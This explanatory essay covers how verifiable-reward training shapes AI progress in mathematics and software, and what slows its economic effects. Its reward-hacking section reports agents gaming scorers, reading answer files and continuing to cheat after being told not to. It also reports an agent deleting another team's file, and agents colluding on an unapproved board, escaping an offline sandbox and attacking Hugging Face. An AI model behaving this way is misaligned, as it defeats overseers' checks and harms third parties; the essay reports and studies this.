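# Automating tasks with verifiable rewards: what limits the technological and social change that follows

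## What verifiable rewards, automation and bottlenecks are

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. AI companies have relied heavily on the method since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. The method best suits mathematics and programming, the fields where AI has since advanced fastest.

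The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that a 2023 model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while a model in the autumn of 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize) in 88 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Google (2026) reported that AI generated 75% of its new code, all of it approved by engineers.

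Little of this shows in the wider economy. A broad gain from automation should show up in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In American business outside farming, productivity grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower, and the revision was bigger than the gap between the year's growth and the long-run average. In the third quarter itself, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year.

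Most work has also changed less than the headlines about mathematics suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says current systems are worse than humans at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6, OpenAI's current family of models, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Patel has no motive to play the technology down, since he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

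### How a program marks an answer

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. The model tries to solve a problem, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The reward is verifiable if a program computes it by checking the result. That program, or any other procedure that does the checking, is called the verifier.

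If a user asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, the verifier can be a set of tests, perhaps forty jumbled lists, each stored with its correct ordering. A computer runs the program on all forty, compares the results with the stored answers, and returns 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. This takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to read the code.

Proofs need a different sort of check. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that software can check every step. A person enters a statement, such as that the sum of two even numbers is always even, and the model writes a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms or previously checked theorems. The proof can be ugly or far too long for any person to follow.

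The two checks differ in how much they cover. Forty tests are only a sample, so a program that passes them may fail on the forty-first list. It may even pass by storing the forty expected answers instead of sorting. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from the verifier without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Lean leaves much less room for it because it checks the entire proof. But Lean can't check whether the typed statement is the one the mathematician had in mind, so a mistake there results in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes answers that pass the check without being correct as the only way RLVR fails. The risk of this failure is fairly large in programming, where tests are nearly always incomplete.

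When a program can't check the answers, developers often score them with a second AI model trained on people's preferences. This second model can grade almost anything, including helpfulness or tone, but it only approximates what people want, and the model being trained can find where the approximation is poor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives the example of flattery, which can sway a learned scorer but doesn't help an answer pass a set of tests.

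For many questions, neither method gives a trustworthy score. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet: "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in five seconds, but testing whether it benefits the general population would require people to follow it for years. A training run needs many scored attempts, and this test would produce only one score, long after the run had ended.

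Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that being easy to verify and having a definite answer are separate properties. Whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but somebody has to go into a laboratory to find out. A poem that must have twelve lines and avoid the letter *e* has no single correct version, but a short program can check any attempt immediately. What matters for training is whether a computer can check the result easily, and this distinction doesn't match the familiar one between exact and soft subjects.

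### Tasks and jobs

A task is one unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do. Distinguishing tasks from jobs prevents confusion, because AI automates tasks and most public worry is about jobs.

Software engineering combines tasks that differ in how easily their results can be checked. Anthropic describes three levels of work that its engineers meet as they gain experience. A beginner fixes a broken export button. A more experienced engineer works out, without instructions, why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The button fix is easy to check because the button either exports the file or doesn't. For the network, the engineer can at least measure the speed afterwards. Nobody can check the plan until next quarter, and even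 then people will argue about whether another plan would have done better.

When AI takes the first of these tasks, the job changes and may well survive. One Anthropic employee reported going about five months without writing any code, and still worked there, directing and reviewing what Claude wrote. Running the work evidently takes more than writing most of the code. Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, but as of August it "led" only about 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Patel reports from the company's published measurements, though that share had risen from under 1% in February.

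### From a test score to a changed society

Claims about the effects of AI often slide between four different things:

1. A model can do a task in a test.
2. People use the model to do that task in real work.
3. The output of the firm, or of the economy, rises.
4. Society changes: what people earn, which jobs exist, how long they live, how governments act.

Each can be true while the next is false, and something particular has to happen in between.

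Adoption, the use of an available technology in actual work, takes a model from the first stage to the second. A test comes with the problem written out, the materials attached and a marking scheme, but at work somebody has to notice that the task suits AI, explain it, give the model access to the right files, and be able to tell a good result from a bad one. The model may also be less reliable on tasks that don't resemble the tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out a string of actions by themselves. They finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a model after it has been trained. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50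 percentage points in six months, though another instance of Claude judged the results, which is a reason for some caution. Both companies build these systems and employ people who know them well. An ordinary firm starts with less of that knowledge, and Anthropic describes the spread of today's models into the wider economy as early.

Once people use AI for a task, output rises only as far as the surrounding work can keep up. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times what they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this is somewhat high as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*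 (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those counts, because research has many other steps that could hold it up.

Computer security is a starker example. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project called Glasswing, a Claude model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software around the world. Repairing them soon became the slow part. Measured by the work AI did, the project was an enormous success within weeks, but the software could become safer only as fast as the flaws were patched.

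The last step, from output to society, depends on who receives the gain and how large it is relative to everything else people spend money and time on. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. If that is right and customers want no more of the product than before, 900 people need other work, but if a lower price makes customers want ten times as much, perhaps no one does. The model's abilities don't determine which of these happens. Courts, schools and legislatures also respond at their own pace. Some social changes may even come before the gains in output. A student may drop a subject, or a parliament may pass a law, because of what AI can do in a test, years before any effect appears in the productivity figures.

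### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is a step whose pace limits the whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little. For example, a household has five loads of laundry, and its washing machine and dryer each take an hour per load. Since one load can wash while another dries, the job takes six hours. With a new washing machine that takes only twenty minutes per load, the first load reaches the dryer forty minutes sooner, but later loads have to wait because the dryer still needs five hours for all five. The job now takes five hours and twenty minutes, which is only about a ninth less, even though washing is three times as fast.

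As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, the human review required before the code could be used became a new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and half-built tools than the company could pursue.

How to relieve a bottleneck depends on the kind of step it is. A second dryer would cut the laundry to three hours and twenty minutes, and the household only has to pay for it. AI can sometimes add capacity in the same way. Anthropic now has Claude look for bugs in every proposed change to its code, which does some of the work of human reviewers. Other steps require time to pass, or people to do something for themselves. For example, Anthropic says that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or turn a stranger into an old friend over a weekend.

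### Two expectations

Some people expect the constraints on AI's effects to disappear within years, because AI will help remove them one after another. Others expect them to last for decades, because there are some steps that no amount of intelligence can speed up much.

People who disagree about this are often closer than they sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published in late November, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Both agreed that the gap was not huge. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be controlling robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

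Change could also be fast in some areas and slow in others. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period of several years, around 2030, in which AI is vastly better than any human at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse than people at most office jobs, and the world economy grows by less than 10% a year. Growth below that limit could still be far higher than any in living memory. How long such a period lasts depends on how many of the remaining steps can be sped up by buying more equipment, as with the dryer, and how many cannot, as with the election.

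## Why tasks with automatic checks are automated first

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a huge number of scored attempts. A person can mark perhaps a few dozen hard answers in a day, while a program can mark millions, so a model can practice far more on a task with an automatic check than on one without.

### One training step

Suppose the training set contains a competition problem whose answer is 84. The model writes eight separate solutions. They differ because the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The verifier compares each final answer with 84 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

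The training program then compares each score with the average for the group. The usual measure is the group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight scores. If two attempts pass, the mean is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 0.433 in this case. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

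Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. This makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, with a cap on how much one step can change their probabilities. Every token in an attempt usually gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the key idea. This is wasteful but tolerable, because over many problems the detours also appear in failed attempts and lose credit there.

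If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which most attempts pass or most fail. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if four pass, each has an advantage of +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases.

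The formula is part of group relative policy optimization, a method the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train its DeepSeekMath model. The previous standard method needed a second neural network to estimate how well an attempt was going. The new method compares attempts with each other, so it doesn't need that network. In 2025 DeepSeek used this kind of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how effective patterns of reasoning emerged from that training without anyone programming them in. By the end of 2025 the method had become what *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning.

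### What makes a task easy to practise

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei named five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
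5. The score can rank many solutions to the same problem.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Its solutions don't need to help with any other problem, because the goal is to find one good arrangement.

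Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is limited support because, as Wei also says, researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to verify, which leaves few hard-to-verify ones for comparison. The law is also only a rule of thumb, since it has no unit of verifiability. But the mechanism behind it is fairly clear from the training step, where a quick, accurate check gives more useful adjustments per hour.

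Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy calls verifiability, the extent to which an AI can "practice" something, the most predictive feature of what AI can learn to do well. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list already includes efficiency and rewardability but not resettability, which may matter a great deal.

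In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a conversation with the mathematics educator, Dwarkesh Patel argues that people overrate verifiability and neglect what he calls "grindability", or how easily a task can be repeated a huge number of times. As evidence, he notes that AI had been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, even though it is very easy to check results such as whether a parcel has been sent. A developer can't run a thousand practice checkouts on Amazon at once, because the site detects and blocks bots. With code, the developer can save a project, start hundreds of identical copies, and ask the model to add the same feature in each.

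Identical starting points also make the comparison fair. In the worked example, each attempt can be judged against the group average because all eight faced the same problem. If eight copies of a model each traded shares on a different day, the one with the highest profit might just have traded on the best day, and training would reinforce whatever it happened to do.

Patel calls this a naive theory from someone outside the AI companies, and one case isn't enough to tell whether websites are hard for AI because of grindability or for other reasons. The argument also depends on models needing many attempts to learn a task, whereas a person can learn a checkout page in one visit. If training methods needed only a few attempts, the bot detectors would matter much less.

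Four kinds of work show how the conditions combine:

| Condition | Code | Mathematics | Drug trials | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success | Usually, for a stated function | Yes for a proof, no for which ideas matter | Mostly, once the trial has a stated goal | Seldom |
| Check within seconds | Yes, if tests exist | Yes, with an answer key or a Lean proof | No: months or years | No: quarters or years |
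| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only as patients and money allow | Hardly |
| Score tracks quality | Partly, since tests are incomplete | Very closely in Lean, less so with answer keys | Well, in a large randomised trial | Poorly |
| Score ranks solutions | Often, by tests passed or running time | Seldom | Yes, by size of effect | Roughly |
| Fresh start from the same point | Yes | Yes | No, though similar patients can stand in | No |

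A large drug trial may be among the most trustworthy tests people have devised, but its result comes far too late for a training run. Management does badly on almost every criterion. A manager who enters a new market gets one outcome, which also depends on competitors and interest rates, and can't go back to try the alternative. Developers may be able to score some parts of such work against a written rubric, but they still can't rerun the year with a different decision.

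Even in mathematics, only part of the work meets the conditions. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois reached the same result a few years later by a route that grew into group theory, the study of symmetry, on which much of modern physics and cryptography rests. The academy of the time rejected Galois's papers, and Patel estimates that it took about a hundred years to see why his approach was the more productive one. Lean would accept complete versions of both proofs, and a training run would reward them equally.

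### Preparing the check in advance

Few tasks are easy to check by nature. Usually somebody has to do work in advance to make checking easy, which Wei describes as front-loading. With an answer key, a marker can grade a competition problem by comparing two numbers instead of solving it. The programming-exercise site LeetCode can run any submission against test cases it already has, so nobody has to do the tedious work of reading a stranger's code for errors. Before Lean can check a proof, somebody has to write the theorem as a formal statement.

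This preparation is done once and helps with checking every attempt. If an engineer takes two days to write a problem and its tests, that is far too much work for marking a single solution but a trivial amount for marking a million. Preparation isn't always enough, though. Wei notes that for a request such as "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help but could still omit a correct answer.

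According to Epoch AI, a research group, developers have to build environments and graders. An environment consists of the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files or a simulated application. A grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, scores each attempt. Epoch AI says the hard parts of producing environments are coordinating a growing number of task writers and keeping the quality high. The supply of automatic checks therefore depends on human labour. For example, copies of websites could remove the bot-detector problem, but someone has to build each copy and keep it close to the original.

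It is less clear how much formal statements have contributed so far. Patel suspects that Lean has mattered little, because the published reasoning behind an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, contained no Lean. Sanderson adds that Google DeepMind's entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad used Lean one year and ordinary language the next. But he notes that a person had to read the unit distance disproof to confirm it. With Lean, a program could extend the existing library of formal mathematics for ten years without human checking, and all the results would be valid, though many might be useless.

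For some tasks, checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, or more. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Computer security has both easy and hard checks. An engineer can test a claim that a program has a certain flaw by running the attack. To confirm that the program has no flaws, the engineer would have to consider every possible input, and a test suite covers only some of them. A formal proof can cover them all, but the program's author has to supply it, and someone has to state exactly what "no flaws" means.

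### Where the method fails

Long tasks produce few successes for a model to learn from. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, with any mistake ruining the result. It finishes correctly in about 0.6% of attempts, so roughly 95% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The model learns nothing from those groups, though each requires eight long runs. Even when a group contains one success, each attempt receives only a single score, which doesn't show where the others went wrong. Developers can give partial credit, for instance for the share of tests passed, or train another model to score individual steps, although a trained scorer is easier to fool.

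A model can also give a correct final answer after writing bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning points clearly to its answer, partly by asking a second model to predict the answer from the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure this, or ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning. This matters a lot to anyone who hopes to oversee a model by reading how it reached a decision, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the answer.

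Reward hacking is a more serious failure because training strengthens it. The advantage formula contains only scores, so an attempt that tricks the verifier gets the same credit as one that completes the task. If seven genuine attempts fail and one that tricks the verifier passes, the passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run,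 an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
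| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the uncertainty is large. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little, but errors of this size could not explain the gap between 1% and 60%. Companies that all rely on reinforcement learning have ended up with very different rates of cheating, and newer models from Google and Anthropic cheat much less than some of their predecessors. It therefore seems that developers can do a good deal to reduce it. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

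In other tests, models often passed automatic checks by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the automatic check overstated their success by more than half. They cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answers from the testing system's files. Some models kept cheating after explicit instructions not to, although an internet search could be considered resourceful when nobody has forbidden it. The strictest prompt cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but with four models a stricter prompt made cheating more common. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

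Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

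In July 2026, something similar happened outside an experiment. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents from the test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

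### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may already produce a correct solution once in fifty attempts, and RLVR may only make that solution more common. If so, what the model learned before RLVR limits what automatic checks can achieve.

The usual evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average success is 2% with one attempt and above 99% with 256. Now suppose that RLVR raises the success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average success with one attempt rises to 40%, which makes the model far more useful, but average success with 256 attempts falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

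Yue and colleagues found broadly similar results in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in their study, standard RLVR often improved success on the first attempt but did not extend the range of problems that models could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This is to be expected because a model that never produces a correct solution is never rewarded for one, so training can only build on solutions that the model already produces occasionally.

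Some later findings also suggest that the abilities were present before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use habits such as backtracking, which base models already have. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who recovered much of the gain in Qwen3 without training by starting its answers with a cue such as "Alright". The paper's own experiments intervene on one base model working on hard competition problems, and trace the gain from reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

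*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR strengthens small steps the model can already do, and that these combine into chains of reasoning the base model didn't have. This is plausible because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The model can therefore become able to do a task that was practically out of reach just by getting more reliable at steps it already knew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also reports gains beyond the base model, using training problems arranged by difficulty.

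Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow the base model. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a proof of any provable theorem, so with unlimited attempts it could already solve any solvable problem. The claim that RLVR adds nothing new is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, and a study that stops at 256 may reach a different conclusion from one that continues to a million.

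For automation, sharpening a model's existing abilities can be as useful as adding new ones. Someone with a perfect verifier could let a base model try a problem 256 times and keep an attempt that passes. Most people who use AI at work have no such verifier, so they need the first answer to be right. Training a model against a check can make its first answer more likely to be right, even when the check is no longer available.

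## What AI has automated in mathematics and software, and what it has not

If automatic checks explain where AI advances, AI should be furthest ahead in mathematics and programming, and within those fields, on the parts a program can check. Both predictions have held so far. The checkable part of mathematics has turned out to include the field's most famous open problem, which few people expected.

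### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

AI has solved hard mathematics problems whose answers people already knew. In July 2025 AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their proofs were in ordinary language, and people graded them. The same month, the best model scored about 5% on the newly launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems. A program grades this test by comparing each answer with a stored one. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

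By then AI was also solving open problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of this to May 2026, when OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had settled. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

The Navier–Stokes result came between those two announcements. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, both in writing and in Lean. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 AI agents and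 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all the agents ran throughout.

Mathematicians have debated how much of this to credit to people and how much to machines since the announcement, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Hours before the announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had published proofs for related fluid equations. They followed two other mathematicians' strategy of repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow and letting the slower motion amplify them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster held back a further result because Lean had not finished checking it.

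In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and says where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is important because of what it implies about prime numbers. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million.

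Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so the code was unlikely to prove the wrong theorem. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by independent programmers in different languages, then checked every step. One of them accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By contrast, mathematicians are still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages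 that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and first shared months ago.

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be reward hacking in the one place that seemed nearly safe from it. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless asked to, but responded with a new checker and a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that the checker can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

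Alpöge contributed ideas and guidance as well as the question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI.

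Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two ways of combining a square grid of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large grids, both are sums of an enormous number of products. Computers routinely use a shortcut to calculate the determinant. The proofs show that there is no such shortcut for the permanent if a method can only add and multiply, because the number of steps can't be kept below any fixed power of the grid's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

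### Posing questions and building theories

De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The rules of chess fix the aim, whereas mathematicians also have to choose what to prove. In all the cases above, people had already made that choice.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that this choice is a large part of the work. The essay is dated 23 August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Ord describes automation as moving up through levels of mathematical work. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which machines took over in the twentieth century. Software such as Mathematica then took over most of the work of rearranging formulas. Proof is the next level, and above it are asking the right questions and opening new fields.

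More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, and worked through them all, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Adding a second machine to judge how interesting each statement was wouldn't help, because even a microsecond per statement is too long. A good mathematician somehow arrives at important questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones.

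Ord also tries to measure how much a question contributes. If writing down a theorem takes 300 bits of information, the question of whether it is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. This is a fair point about information but a poor guide to effort, because finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would also add only one bit, and it has taken 167 years of work.

The history of new fields is better evidence. In the nineteenth century mathematicians began to study curved spaces, spaces with more than three dimensions, and fractals. Ord says that someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand. A lack of skill at proof clearly doesn't explain why it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them.

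Ord claims only that there is very little evidence on whether AI can do these things. Nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, so developers also lack a verifiable reward for training that skill. A model may have acquired it by reading mathematics or learning to prove theorems, but there is no obvious way to tell.

Patel accepts that AI has progressed most in the most verifiable parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. But Patel argues that if AI can't ask powerful questions, it didn't need that ability to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Patel adds that the missing abilities matter more in mathematics, where the aim is to understand, than in AI research, where a method only has to work.

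A committee selected the Millennium problems because mathematicians had already spent decades finding out that they were important, so solving one is not evidence that a system can find important problems itself. But mathematics has a very large number of open questions, and a system that only answers them could keep producing major results for a long time.

The Riemann proof poses more of a challenge to Ord's distinction between routine proof and more inventive work. Williams notes that Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that on very early analysis the proof appears to use the full power of existing work in two advanced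 areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. That sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. Alpöge supplied part of it, but says some of the most surprising ideas were Claude's. So AI can probably do some of the inventive work that Ord places above routine proof, at least when a person points it in the right direction. How much it invented will remain unclear until people understand the proof.

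That may take a while. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). One expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously. Just before the Navier–Stokes proof appeared, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well without the answer, so most of the problem's value lay in what people would learn while solving it.

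### A search that AI can do and a question it hasn't answered

The search for complicated elliptic curves shows a limit to automation even in mathematics where a computer can check the results. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, such as (3, 5), since 5² = 3³ − 2. A geometric rule combines known points into new ones. The curve's rank is the smallest number of starting points needed to produce all the others, apart from a few special points. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, but a computer can quickly check that a list of points lies on the curve and that none of them follows from the rest.

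The search for elliptic curves of high rank suits AI well. *Zahlentheorie*, in the German magazine Spektrum, reports that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that the last advance by people had taken 18 years. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, says Claude needed only days to beat the old record. In October three mathematicians, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on the curve, which anyone can check.

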